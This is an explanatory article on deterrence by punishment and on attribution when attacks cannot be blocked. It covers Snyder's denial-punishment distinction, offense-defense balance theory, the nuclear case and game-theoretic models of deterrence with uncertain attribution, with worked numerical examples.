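# Deterrence by Punishment and Attribution When Attacks Cannot Be Blocked

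## Blocking an attack, punishing an attacker and knowing who did it

Deterrence means trying to keep someone from doing harm by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. A defender can make an attack likely to fail, or threaten to punish the attacker afterwards. Some attacks cannot be stopped once they are under way, so the defender can only threaten punishment. That threat depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack with enough confidence to act.

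### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), a book about military strategy in the Cold War. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, even if the attack succeeds. Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, credits Snyder with being the first to see this distinction, which he had already sketched in a shorter piece two years before the book.

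A bicycle lock works by denial. A thief who expects the owner to return before he can saw through it will look elsewhere. A speed camera works by punishment. It doesn't physically stop a driver from speeding, but a fine arrives in the mail a week or two later. Road policing generally works this way, and *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits* (2024), a paper on Finland, describes it as an effort to create a credible risk of punishment.

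Military deterrence by denial requires an army strong enough to stop an invasion where it starts. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) contrasts such an army with "tripwires", small forces that a government stations in an invader's path although they are too weak to stop an invasion. Overrunning them triggers retaliation, in the classic case with nuclear weapons, and the prospect of that retaliation is supposed to deter the invader.

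In a passage Yamashita quotes in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder wrote that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defense reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A country can have one without the other. As Torsvoll summarizes the argument, a state may be able to repel an invasion but unable to devastate the invader's homeland, or able to devastate that homeland but unable to hold its own border. So knowing that nobody can block a certain kind of attack does not settle whether anyone will carry it out.

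The line between denial and punishment is a little blurred, as Snyder conceded. A defending army kills invaders, so even a failed invasion inflicts losses on the invader. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, includes such losses in its definition of denial, which is convincing an adversary that the attack will not succeed with anything close to acceptable losses. But denial, unlike punishment, works without attribution. A lock can stop a thief even if nobody ever learns who he is.

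### What a threat of punishment needs

Between an attack and a punishment that could have prevented it lie five links:

1. The victim notices that an attack has taken place.
2. The victim identifies the attacker.
3. The victim, or someone acting for the victim, can reach the attacker.
4. The victim is willing to punish.
5. The attacker expected all this beforehand, and cared.

Noticing an attack is often difficult, and failing to notice one is called detection failure. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who worked out much of this reasoning in the eighteenth century, used the example of coinage fraud in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. By the time a forger is caught, he has probably committed the same offense many times undetected, so a punishment that outweighs only the profit from the one known offense leaves forgery profitable overall. One detection failure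 also tends to lead to more. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* that inspectors collect data only where they look, so an inspector who stops visiting a place that seems safe will not learn when it becomes dangerous. The opposite error is a false alarm, which means believing that an attack has taken place when none has.

Tracing a cyberattack to a computer does not reveal who used it, and identifying that person does not reveal who ordered the attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists attackers' presumption that they can plausibly claim innocence afterwards among the reasons cyberattacks may be hard to deter. Blaming the wrong party does more harm than identifying no one, because an innocent party is punished while the real attacker goes free. How much confidence a government needs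 before it responds depends on the response. An air strike requires more than an accusation does because the government cannot take it back.

Even a defender who knows for certain who carried out an attack cannot punish an attacker who is out of reach. The attacker may live under a government that refuses to hand over suspects, or may have died in the attack. A group with no territory and few possessions has little to retaliate against.

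The Cold War is the standard example of deterrence being in doubt because the defender might be unwilling to retaliate, even though the attacker's identity would be clear. If Soviet armies had crossed into West Germany, everyone would have known whose they were, and the United States had the weapons to retaliate. But Yamashita recounts that once the Soviet Union could strike the American mainland in return, Europeans began to doubt that an American president would use those weapons.

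Groups face a further difficulty because their members must agree. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that after a real attack each of four allies independently has an 80 percent chance of voting to retaliate. The coalition then retaliates 82 percent of the time if three votes suffice, but only 41 percent of the time if the vote must be unanimous. Unanimity also makes mistaken retaliation less likely. If each ally has a 10 percent chance of voting to retaliate on a false alarm, the coalition strikes an innocent state about 37 times in 10,000 under the three-vote rule and once in 10,000 under unanimity. Aambø acknowledges that real allies share intelligence and talk to each other, so their votes would not be independent, but there would still be a tradeoff between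 failing to retaliate after a real attack and striking an innocent state.

Willingness to punish can also fade because the threat has worked. In the Finnish speeding paper's game, the police have a reason to patrol only while more than half of the drivers speed. The exact threshold depends on the game's payoffs, but the pattern is more general, because patrols cost money and look wasteful when nobody speeds.

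The last link, the attacker's expectation, is what deters. Everything else on the list happens after the attack, too late to prevent it, and can affect the attacker's choice only through that expectation. A forensic laboratory that attackers believe in deters them quite well even if it can identify no one, but a secret one deters nobody, however capable it is. In a scenario in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), a state planning a cyberattack on another's power grids and ports carefully examines how well the defender can detect and attribute it before deciding. Theories of crime, as summarized in *Prosecution of complex criminal networks* (2025), likewise assume that ordinary offenders respond to how certain, severe and swift they perceive punishment to be.

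### When the threat outweighs the gain

Bentham's first rule of punishment was that its value must outweigh the profit of the offense. Otherwise, he thought, the offense was sure to happen and the punishment inflicted suffering for nothing. Another of his works, *The Rationale of Punishment*, counts as profit every advantage, real or apparent, that moved the offender to act. This includes revenge, fame and the advancement of a cause as well as money.

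In current terms, punishment deters an attack when the expected punishment exceeds the expected gain. Expected punishment is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, multiplied by what the punishment costs the attacker. If *p* is that chance, *C* the cost of the punishment and *G* the gain, the condition is

*p* × *C* > *G*

If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if punished, in whatever units they use to compare the two, the threat deters them only if the chance of punishment is more than 10 percent. At 9 percent, the expected punishment is 9, so the attack is still worthwhile. If the attacker does not mind the punishment at all, perhaps because they expect to die anyway, then *C* is zero. *p* × *C* is then zero at any probability, and better attribution makes no difference. An attacker is undeterrable if no feasible threat of punishment would stop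 them. Attackers can also be undeterrable because they want the gain too much. Someone who values it at 150 will accept even a certain punishment of 100.

The chance *p* combines most of the links above. Suppose the victim has a 90 percent chance of noticing the attack, a 50 percent chance of then identifying the attacker, a 60 percent chance of being able to reach an identified attacker, and a 50 percent chance of being willing to punish. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 13.5 percent, just enough to deter our attacker with a gain of 10. If the chance of identification drops to one in three, *p* falls to 9 percent, which is too low to deter that attacker. Perfect identification would raise *p* only to 27 percent, so an attacker with a gain of 30 would still go ahead, even knowing that the victim would identify them if it noticed the attack.

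*When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009) describes a denial threat as one that reduces the benefits of an attack and a punishment threat as one that increases its costs. In the same calculation, a defense that stops half of all attempts cuts an expected gain of 10 to 5, and the break-even chance of punishment falls to 5 percent. When nothing can stop an attack, the attacker is certain to get the whole gain, and deterrence depends entirely on punishment.

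Published versions of the condition differ on whether a punished attacker keeps the gain. The simple version assumes so, as when a spy goes to prison after the secrets have reached his employer. Aambø assumes that an attacker receives either the gain or the punishment and never both, which lowers the required chance from *G*/*C* to *G*/(*G* + *C*). A formula by the political scientist Alexander George that Yamashita reproduces has the same structure. The difference is small when the punishment is ten times the gain, as in the example, where the required chance falls from 10 percent to about 9 percent. It is large when the punishment equals the gain, because even certain punishment only brings the attacker to break-even under the simple version, while a chance of just over one half is enough under Aambø's. The simple version suits attacks whose effects nobody can reverse.

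The attacker may also lose something by holding back. For instance, leaders who comply with a threat may lose support at home. In Schaub's account, the attacker therefore compares the expected value of defying the threat with the expected value of complying. If our attacker would lose 5 by holding back, the expected punishment has to outweigh 15, and the required chance of punishment rises from 10 to 15 percent.

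Bentham thought a victim who rarely identifies anyone could make up for it with harsher punishment. His seventh rule says that the less certain a punishment is, the greater it must be. At a 1 percent chance of punishment, for example, a punishment above 1,000 still deters an attack that would gain 10. There are two reasons to doubt that this trade works so smoothly in practice. First, a government may be less willing to carry out a more severe punishment. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph, rates the probability of retaliation as generally lower for deterrence by punishment than for denial, because a government hesitates to carry out a hugely destructive threat when the other side can answer in kind. Doubling *C* gains nothing if it halves *p*. Second, *Prosecution of complex criminal networks* reports that studies of crime have consistently found the perceived likelihood of enforcement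 to matter more than severity alone, which is a reason to be wary of treating *p* and *C* as interchangeable.

An older objection is that angry or desperate people do not calculate at all. Bentham replied that everyone calculates, even madmen, though some do so less exactly than others. He may have been too confident, but someone who reasons badly can still be deterred by fear of prison. Only a person who does not fear the punishment is beyond the reach of any threat, however well that person reasons. Bentham also recognized in his sixth rule that a punishment with the same name does not cause the same pain in two different people. The 100 in the example is therefore one attacker's value for the sentence, and another attacker may put the same sentence at 20.

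### Watching beforehand and investigating afterwards

Preventive surveillance means monitoring people or activities to stop an attack before it happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might make it necessary on a very large scale. Retrospective investigation means examining evidence and stored records only after an attack, to find who did it. The same camera can serve both purposes if a guard watches the live feed and a detective reviews the recording after a break-in.

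Investigating an attack cannot help its first victim. Any protection it offers comes from deterring people who expect to be caught. If no attack can be blocked, how much security can identifying and punishing attackers provide?

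## Two definitions of offense dominance

A world in which nobody can block attacks is usually called "offense-dominant", but whether attackers can do as they please in an offense-dominant world depends on how the term is defined. Under the denial-based definition, offense dominates when attacking is easier or cheaper than blocking the attack. Under the attribution-based definition, offense dominates only when defenders can neither block an attack nor reliably identify and punish the attacker.

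Most of the literature uses the denial-based definition, which comes from the study of land war. The attribution-based definition extends to other technologies an argument that a founder of the theory made about nuclear weapons.

### The cost of attacking and the cost of blocking

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He wanted to explain the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts. The dilemma eases when defense has the advantage, because a state can then protect itself without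 gravely endangering its neighbors.

Jervis separated two questions about the offense-defense balance. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer largely determines whether the two end up in an arms race. Suppose 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If a rival spends an extra $100 million, the state can restore its safety with $50 million, the rival needs only $25 million to answer that, and the increases keep shrinking. If it takes two dollars to offset one, each response is twice as large as the last.

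Jervis's other question is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. This matters most in a crisis. In 1914 European governments believed that whoever moved first could win quickly, so they felt strong pressure to attack first. They learned only after acting on this belief that trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage.

Later writers mostly kept the question about cost and dropped the one about striking first. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann treated first-strike advantage as a separate concept. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to beat $1 billion of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defense has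 the advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extended this ratio to attacks that have nothing to do with territory. Let *A* be what the attacker invests, *D* what the defender invests, and *F*(*A*, *D*) the degree of success the attacker can expect. For a chosen level of success *S*\*, their measure is

*R*(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*}

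This is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would get the attacker that much success. It inverts Glaser and Kaufmann's fraction so that a larger number means an easier attack. In the example above, it is one third.

The ratio can change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall, which an attacker can go around if it covers only half the border, so covering the whole border makes the wall much more than twice as effective. In their models of invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra spending by both sides favors the attacker at first, because there are still gaps to exploit. At high enough levels it favors the defender, who has by then covered most of the gaps. They argue that missile defense probably does not meet the conditions for this pattern, so a government shouldn't expect growing budgets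 on both sides to end its vulnerability to missiles.

*F* measures only how well the attack goes and leaves out what happens to the attacker afterwards. Suppose a missile costs the attacker 1 and stopping it would cost the defender 100, which gives offense a large advantage. If retaliation would cost the attacker 10,000 and has a 95 percent chance of happening, the attack's expected cost, including punishment, is 9,501. If the chance of retaliation is one in a thousand, the expected cost is 11. Once that chance passes about 1 percent, attacking costs more than blocking, so counting punishment can reverse offense's advantage. Whether the attacker is deterred depends on what the attack would gain, which this comparison leaves out.

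### Jervis on nuclear weapons

In the same 1978 article, Jervis noted general agreement that defense against nuclear weapons was impossible. He called the situation "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence", because an attacker would be destroyed in turn. He wrote that, for the questions he was asking, the result was "the equivalent of the primacy of the defense".

He gave four reasons. Most depend on second-strike capability, which means having forces that would survive a surprise attack and could then devastate the attacker.

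1. Security is relatively cheap. The United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and most of that paid for redundant systems as insurance.
2. Both sides can have a second-strike capability at once, so one side's safety does not come at the other's expense.
3. Neither side has to react quickly when the other builds more weapons. A state can cancel out its rival's spending on a disarming first strike by spending much less on protecting its own forces.
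4. Neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

The third reason is that the result of the dollar-for-dollar test depends on what is being defended. Nuclear weapons favor defense if it is a missile submarine, because protecting the submarine is cheap compared with finding and sinking it. They favor offense if it is a city, since protecting a city from missiles is close to hopeless.

Jervis's claim was also narrower than it may sound. He asked whether two states that would both rather be left alone could both feel safe, and he thought nuclear weapons made this possible. He saw that problems remained, because each side had interests well beyond its homeland and security now depended on each believing that the other would risk total destruction before giving up its vital interests.

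He did not ask how the victim would know whom to retaliate against, and in 1978 he hardly needed to. Few states had nuclear weapons, only two had enough to destroy each other as societies, and early-warning satellites could detect where a missile was launched. But all four reasons depend on the victim knowing who attacked. If the victim can't identify the attacker, its submarines have no target for their missiles. No amount of spending on submarines then buys security, neither side is safer when both have them, and protecting them from a first strike doesn't help. The fourth reason is reversed, since an attacker who expects to remain unknown may well gain by striking first.

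Jervis's argument shows that an attack nobody can block need not give offense the advantage. But the argument holds only for attackers whom the victim can identify and is able and willing to punish, which is why the attribution-based definition has two conditions.

### A third category

Jack Levy argued in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) that the offense-defense balance means something different in the nuclear era, so hypotheses about earlier wars do not carry over. Before 1945, an offensive advantage meant that a state could defeat an enemy's army and then occupy its country. A nuclear missile can destroy the country without defeating the army, but it cannot occupy territory. Under the old hypothesis, an offensive advantage makes war more likely, partly because it makes conquest quick and profitable. That reasoning does not obviously apply to a weapon whose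 use would leave little worth conquering and bring the same destruction on the attacker.

Levy's objection matters in practice because the choice of definition can reverse the result of a historical test. Great powers have not fought an all-out war with each other since more than one of them acquired nuclear weapons. This long peace supports the hypothesis that offensive advantage causes war if nuclear weapons count as favoring defense, as Jervis proposed, but it is evidence against the hypothesis if they count as favoring offense because nobody can block them.

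James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), agreed with Jervis on this point and counted the nuclear revolution in the hypothesis's favor. He still found the hypothesis's record in Europe "decidedly mixed", because war was less frequent in periods when offense had more of an advantage. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe's summary, his explanation is that offensive advantage on land may make a war's outcome less predictable and so deter risk-averse leaders. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, had thought the available data clearly confirmed the hypothesis. Because two careful scholars disagree this much, the history of conventional war alone is a weak guide to the effects of an offense-dominant technology.

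Karen Ruth Adams's *Attack and Conquer?* (2003) avoids having to class nuclear weapons as either offensive or defensive by replacing the two-way balance with a three-way one of offense, defense and deterrence. It sets out the technological causes of each kind of dominance and tests whether they explain attack and conquest among great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. This in effect answers Levy. If deterrence dominance is a separate condition, researchers don't have to treat a missile force as defensive, and they can study the effects of deterrence without inferring them from trench warfare.

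Adams found that her technological variable was a statistically significant predictor of both attack and conquest. Testing both is useful because punishment might prevent conquest without preventing raids or border clashes that nobody thinks worth a nuclear response. Statistical significance means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the pattern, but it doesn't measure how much safer a state becomes when deterrence dominates.

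The small number of nuclear states also limits what any such dataset can show. Five great powers had tested nuclear weapons by 1997: the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Counting from those tests, they had about 215 combined years as nuclear states, and none was conquered. If each year were an independent trial, that record would still be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a yearly conquest risk of about 1.4 percent. At that rate, a state would have roughly even odds of being conquered within fifty years.

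The years are also not independent, which further weakens the evidence. Most fall within the Cold War, when two superpowers led rival alliances and people remembered the Second World War. These conditions arose at about the same time as nuclear weapons, and we cannot tell from a handful of states how much each contributed to the absence of conquest. The sample is consistent with the view that nuclear threats prevent conquest, and the conquest of a nuclear power would have counted against that view.

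Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney, in *Offense-defense theory* (2005), used a different kind of test, and their results cast doubt on the theory. They counted wars and militarized disputes across the whole international system and modeled how the counts changed over time. They tested whether shifts in the balance affected the likelihood of conflict, and whether the theory explained conflict better than its rivals did. Their results may differ from Adams's partly because of what each study counted. A count of all wars would include the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, in which neither side had nuclear weapons to deter the other. If deterrence protects only states that can retaliate, a system-wide count could easily miss its effect.

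None of these studies provides much evidence about anonymous attackers. A state that conquers another has to send an army and keep it there, so its identity is never in doubt. The history of great-power war therefore shows only what happens when victims cannot block an attack but know who made it.

### Four combinations

A defender may or may not be able to block an attack, and the victim may or may not be able to identify and punish the attacker. The table lists one technology for each of the four combinations.

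| | The victim can identify and punish the attacker | The victim cannot identify or cannot punish the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The defender can block the attack | A tank invasion of a well-prepared country. Offense dominates under neither definition. | A cyberattack through a software flaw on a well-funded defender. Offense dominates under neither definition. |
| The defender cannot block the attack | A nuclear missile attack by one great power on another. Offense dominates under the denial-based definition only. | A secret release of a contagious pathogen. Offense dominates under both definitions. |

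Some of these placements are debatable. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that antitank missiles had restored the defense's advantage. Jervis put the price of a missile at $20,000 and a tank at $500,000, so a defender could use 25 missiles on each tank and break even. He added that closer study of the war had cast doubt on this conclusion. Whichever side the weapons favor, a defender can tell who sent the tanks without an investigation.

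The cyberattack is in the top row because the defender has a large budget. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, heavy investment on both sides eventually favors defense, because the defender finds and closes more of the flaws that an attacker could use. A small hospital that runs the same software as a large bank but has only one overworked technician may belong in the bottom row. Some cyberattacks can be traced, but the example concerns attackers who have covered their tracks or live where the victim cannot reach them.

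A contagious pathogen is hard to block because people can pass it on before they know they are ill. Its release may also be hard to attribute because the outbreak could look natural, and the victim may not realize there was an attack. Better vaccines and cleaner indoor air could move some pathogens to the top row, and better forensics could move some releases to the left column.

Of the cases in the table, the two definitions classify only the nuclear missile differently. They can also give different results when blocking is possible but expensive, a case the table leaves out because it treats blocking as a yes-or-no matter. Suppose a defender can stop an anonymous attack, but only by spending ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. Offense dominates under the denial-based definition, because attacking is cheaper, but not under the attribution-based definition, because the defender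 can block the attack. A rich government might accept that price to protect a few buildings, but could not pay it for every town. For the table to be useful, "can block" has to mean at a price the defender can keep paying.

### What each definition implies for policy

Someone who thinks that nuclear missiles make the world offense-dominant will look for ways to stop them, such as building defenses, restricting the technology or catching attackers before they act. Someone who uses the attribution-based definition will want to preserve the threat of punishment, which sometimes requires the opposite policy. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited the defenses each could build against the other's missiles. Agreeing to stay vulnerable makes no sense if the only question is how easily a defender can block an attack.

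When deterrence depends on punishment, missile defenses can help an attacker. A state that strikes first might destroy most of its rival's missiles and then use its defenses to stop the few fired in retaliation. Jervis therefore lists the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among the rare agreements to ban weapons that are useful for attacking, even though it covered defensive missiles.

Outside the nuclear case, preserving the threat of punishment would require forensic laboratories, records that investigators can search after an attack, and extradition agreements. For the cyberattack in the top right cell, defense is the sensible priority under either definition, since fixing the flaw works whether or not anyone finds the attacker. For the secret pathogen, neither blocking nor punishment is available yet. A government can try to develop one or the other, or it can try to stop attackers beforehand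 through controls on materials or preventive surveillance. How far better identification could replace surveillance is a separate question, but the attribution-based definition makes it possible to ask, whereas under the denial-based definition even perfect forensics would not change whether offense dominates.

The harm from misclassifying a technology depends on the direction of the mistake. A government that wrongly believes it can identify attackers will neglect other precautions and discover its error only after an attack it could neither stop nor punish. The opposite mistake may lead it to watch its whole population unnecessarily. If the attack could kill millions, the first mistake looks worse. But the second is likely to last longer, because when no attacks occur, it is hard to tell whether surveillance prevented them or there were none to prevent.

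Greater offense dominance does not always mean greater danger. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A high defensive advantage is best for them, because a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. An intermediate offensive advantage is worst, because the states pay for large arsenals and any wars are long and destructive. A high offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. This last result should not reassure anyone about pathogens, because an epidemic keeps spreading whatever the attacker wants, whereas a war of conquest can end once the attacker has won.

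### Governments and lone individuals

The nuclear missile is in the bottom left cell because a great power holds it. Suppose a small group steals one warhead and hides it in a shipping container. The warhead is the same and still hard to stop, but now there is no launch for a satellite to detect. Even if investigators identify the group, it has no cities to threaten in return. Under the attribution-based definition, offense dominates in this case.

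Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because each balance is relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. For example, the balance for country A attacking country B can differ from the balance for B attacking A if only one of them has mountains on its side of the border. Garfinkel and Dafoe take the balance for a whole system of actors to mean something like the balance for a typical pair within it.

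A typical pair is a reasonable guide to land war, because only countries can conquer countries and there are few of them, but it is a poor guide when one person can do great harm. Suppose 10 governments and 10,000 individuals are able to release a dangerous pathogen, and investigators would almost certainly identify whoever did it. Suppose also that the threat of punishment deters all the governments and all but 10 of the individuals. A typical pair then looks very safe, and so does the average over all possible attackers. But if nobody can block the attack, any one of the 10 remaining individuals can carry it out.

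Punishment tends to fail for different reasons against governments and lone individuals. A government has a lot to lose and is one of only a few suspects, but it may be able to retaliate against anyone who punishes it. A lone individual usually cannot retaliate, and the police can make an arrest once they have a name. But there are many more suspects to search through, and the attacker may not mind being caught. A measure that helps deter one kind of attacker may therefore do nothing to deter the other. For example, more missile submarines strengthen the threat against a hostile government but do not help deter a lone individual.

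Governments may also have a reason for restraint that fits neither definition. A state that releases a contagious disease risks infecting its own people, even if nobody learns where the outbreak began. That risk would not deter an individual who wants as many people as possible to die, and it would matter less to a government that could secretly vaccinate its own population.

Levy's warning about carrying hypotheses from one setting to another applies here too. Jervis thought offensive advantage was dangerous largely because it gives frightened states a reason to attack first. A government afraid of an unknown individual has no army to attack. At most, it can arrest people before they act, which requires knowing who they are.

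Blocking depends less on who the attacker is. A vaccine that works against a pathogen works no matter who released it or why, although a well-equipped state may be better at choosing a pathogen the vaccine does not cover. A single label based on denial can therefore cover both governments and individuals without misleading people too badly. A single label based on attribution would be too misleading, because "pathogens are offense-dominant" might be false of a government that expects investigators to trace an outbreak back to it, and true of a person who expects to die in the first week.

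## Models of punishment when the attacker is uncertain

The condition *p* × *C* > *G* treats the chance of punishment as fixed, which is reasonable when there is only one suspect. When there are several, the evidence against each depends partly on how the others behave, so one attacker can change the chance that the defender punishes another. For example, a burglar is less likely to be punished in a town where the police already have a notorious burglar to suspect.

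In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model deterrence when the attacker is uncertain, with cyberattacks in mind. Their model has several possible attackers, evidence that may mislead, and a defender who wants to punish only the guilty.

### Several suspects and an ambiguous signal

Events in the model happen in this order:

1. With probability γ, chance gives one of *n* possible attackers an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. Otherwise nobody can attack.
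2. The defender sees a signal *s*, which stands for all the evidence about what happened, such as the location of the servers or the style of the malicious code. One possible signal, the null signal, means that everything looks normal.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

Let πᵢ(*s*) be the probability of signal *s* after attacker *i* attacks, and π₀(*s*) its probability when nobody has attacked. These probabilities cover every kind of attribution error. A false alarm is any non-null signal when nobody has attacked, and a detection failure is the null signal after an attack. Misidentification is possible whenever attacks by different attackers can produce the same signal.

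Attacker *i* gains *xᵢ* from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so *xᵢ* is the gain as a fraction of the loss from punishment. The defender loses *K* when someone attacks. It recovers *yᵢ*, which is less than *K*, if it retaliates against the guilty party. Retaliation might interrupt an attack in progress, for example, or build a reputation that discourages later ones. If the defender retaliates against an innocent party, it gets *yᵢ* − 1, which is a net loss. Each attacker knows its own *xᵢ*, and only the defender knows *yᵢ*.

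Now let *rᵢ*(*s*) be the chance that the defender retaliates against *i* after signal *s*. Attacker *i* attacks if its gain is larger than the cutoff

*xᵢ*\* = Σₛ [πᵢ(*s*) − π₀(*s*)] × *rᵢ*(*s*)

where Σₛ means adding up over all signals. The cutoff is the amount by which attacking raises the chance of punishment. π₀(*s*) comes off because the defender might punish *i* after a false alarm even if *i* holds back. Suppose retaliation follows 80 percent of *i*'s attacks and also 20 percent of the occasions when nobody attacks. Attacking then adds only 60 points to the risk, so *i* attacks whenever the gain is more than 0.6 of the cost of punishment. Punishing the innocent is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence, because attackers have less to lose by being guilty.

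The defender's belief that *i* is guilty depends on the signal and on how often each attacker attacks. If *pᵢ* is the chance that *i* attacks when it has the opportunity, the probability that *i* attacked, given signal *s*, is

βᵢ(*s*) = γ × *pᵢ* × πᵢ(*s*) / { *n* × π₀(*s*) + γ × Σⱼ *pⱼ* × [πⱼ(*s*) − π₀(*s*)] }

This is a posterior, meaning a belief after seeing the evidence. The numerator is how often *i*'s attacks produce the signal, and the denominator is how often anything does, including attacks by every attacker *j* and false alarms.

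The defender retaliates against *i* if

*yᵢ* > 1 − βᵢ(*s*)

The right-hand side is the chance that *i* is innocent. A defender with a *yᵢ* of 0.3 retaliates only when it is more than 70 percent sure that *i* is guilty. Baliga and colleagues assume that no defender retaliates after the null signal.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

Suppose there are two attackers and, on every occasion, one of them has an opportunity to attack, so γ is 1. A single alarm appears with probability 0.8 after an attack by either of them and with probability 0.05 when nobody attacks. At first, each attacks on 20 percent of its opportunities, so over 1,000 occasions each has 500 opportunities and makes 100 attacks. The table shows what the defender sees, and what changes if attacker 1 starts attacking on 60 percent of its opportunities.

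| Source of the alarms, per 1,000 occasions | Attacker 1 attacks 20% of the time | Attacker 1 attacks 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by attacker 1 | 80 | 240 |
| Attacks by attacker 2 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 40 | 30 |
| All alarms | 200 | 350 |
| Chance that attacker 2 is responsible for an alarm | 40% | 23% |

The formula gives the same answers, 0.16/0.40 and 0.16/0.70. Attacker 2 is less suspect only because attacker 1 is more suspect. Attacker 2's behavior and the evidence its attacks leave have not changed.

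The effect on attacker 2's choice can be large. A defender with a *y* of 0.65 punishes anyone more than 35 percent likely to be guilty. If each attacker is 40 percent likely to be guilty, the defender retaliates against both after every alarm, which the model allows, and attacker 2's cutoff is 0.8 − 0.05, or 0.75. If attacker 2 is only 23 percent likely to be guilty, the defender leaves it alone, so its cutoff falls to zero and it can attack for any gain. A more cautious defender, who punishes only on better than even odds, would not punish either attacker even in the first case, because suspicion is split equally between them.

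When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, a relationship economists call strategic complementarity. The effect is limited because attacker 2 draws more suspicion as its attack rate approaches the other attacker's. If both attack 60 percent of the time, the chance that attacker 2 is responsible for an alarm is 48 percent, higher than at the start, since a smaller share of alarms is false. Suspicion of an attacker depends mostly on how aggressive it is compared with the others. Baliga and colleagues use this to prove that their model has exactly one equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that nobody has a reason to depart from. Models of crime waves often have several equilibria, because more crime overstretches the police, so the same town could settle at a low or a high crime rate.

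Less aggressive attackers benefit most from uncertain attribution. If the defender blamed every attack on the most aggressive attacker, all the others could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues therefore object to governments' tendency to plan deterrence one adversary at a time.

The number of suspects also matters. With *n* attackers who each attack 20 percent of the time in this illustration, each is 80/*n* percent likely to be guilty after an alarm, which is 0.8 percent when *n* is 100. An alarm that shows only that someone attacked is therefore nearly useless against a large pool of individuals, and the evidence has to point to a particular one.

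An attacker can also plant evidence. In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate others. Its best choice is an aggressive party whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe evidence against that party. American officials accused Russia of imitating North Korea when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

### Improvements that strengthen deterrence and improvements that backfire

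In the illustration, removing every false alarm raises the defender's belief that attacker 2 is guilty only from 40 to 50 percent in the first case and from 23 to 25 percent in the second. Attacker 2 is protected by the defender's inability to tell the two attackers apart. Suppose instead that each attacker has its own alarm. An attack sets off the attacker's own alarm with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.1, and each alarm sounds with probability 0.025 when nobody attacks. Even if attacker 1 attacks 60 percent of the time, attacker 2 is now 61 percent likely to be guilty when its own alarm sounds. The defender detects as many attacks as before, but attacker 2's cutoff rises from zero to 0.675.

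Baliga and colleagues prove that some improvements never make attacks more frequent:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies who made the additional ones;
- reducing false alarms;
- detecting more attacks of every kind, if the evidence about who made them is as good as before;
- failing to notice attacks that the defender would otherwise have noticed without punishing the attacker.

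The last of these is odd because it means discarding information. But when the defender detects an attack and cannot attribute it to the right party, suspicion still falls on someone. This makes the evidence that the defender would use against other attackers less reliable, and the real attacker escapes punishment whether or not the defender detects the attack.

For the same reason, detecting more attacks can make things worse. Baliga and colleagues give an example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent of its own. An attack that looks Israeli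 is then 76 percent likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certain to be Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

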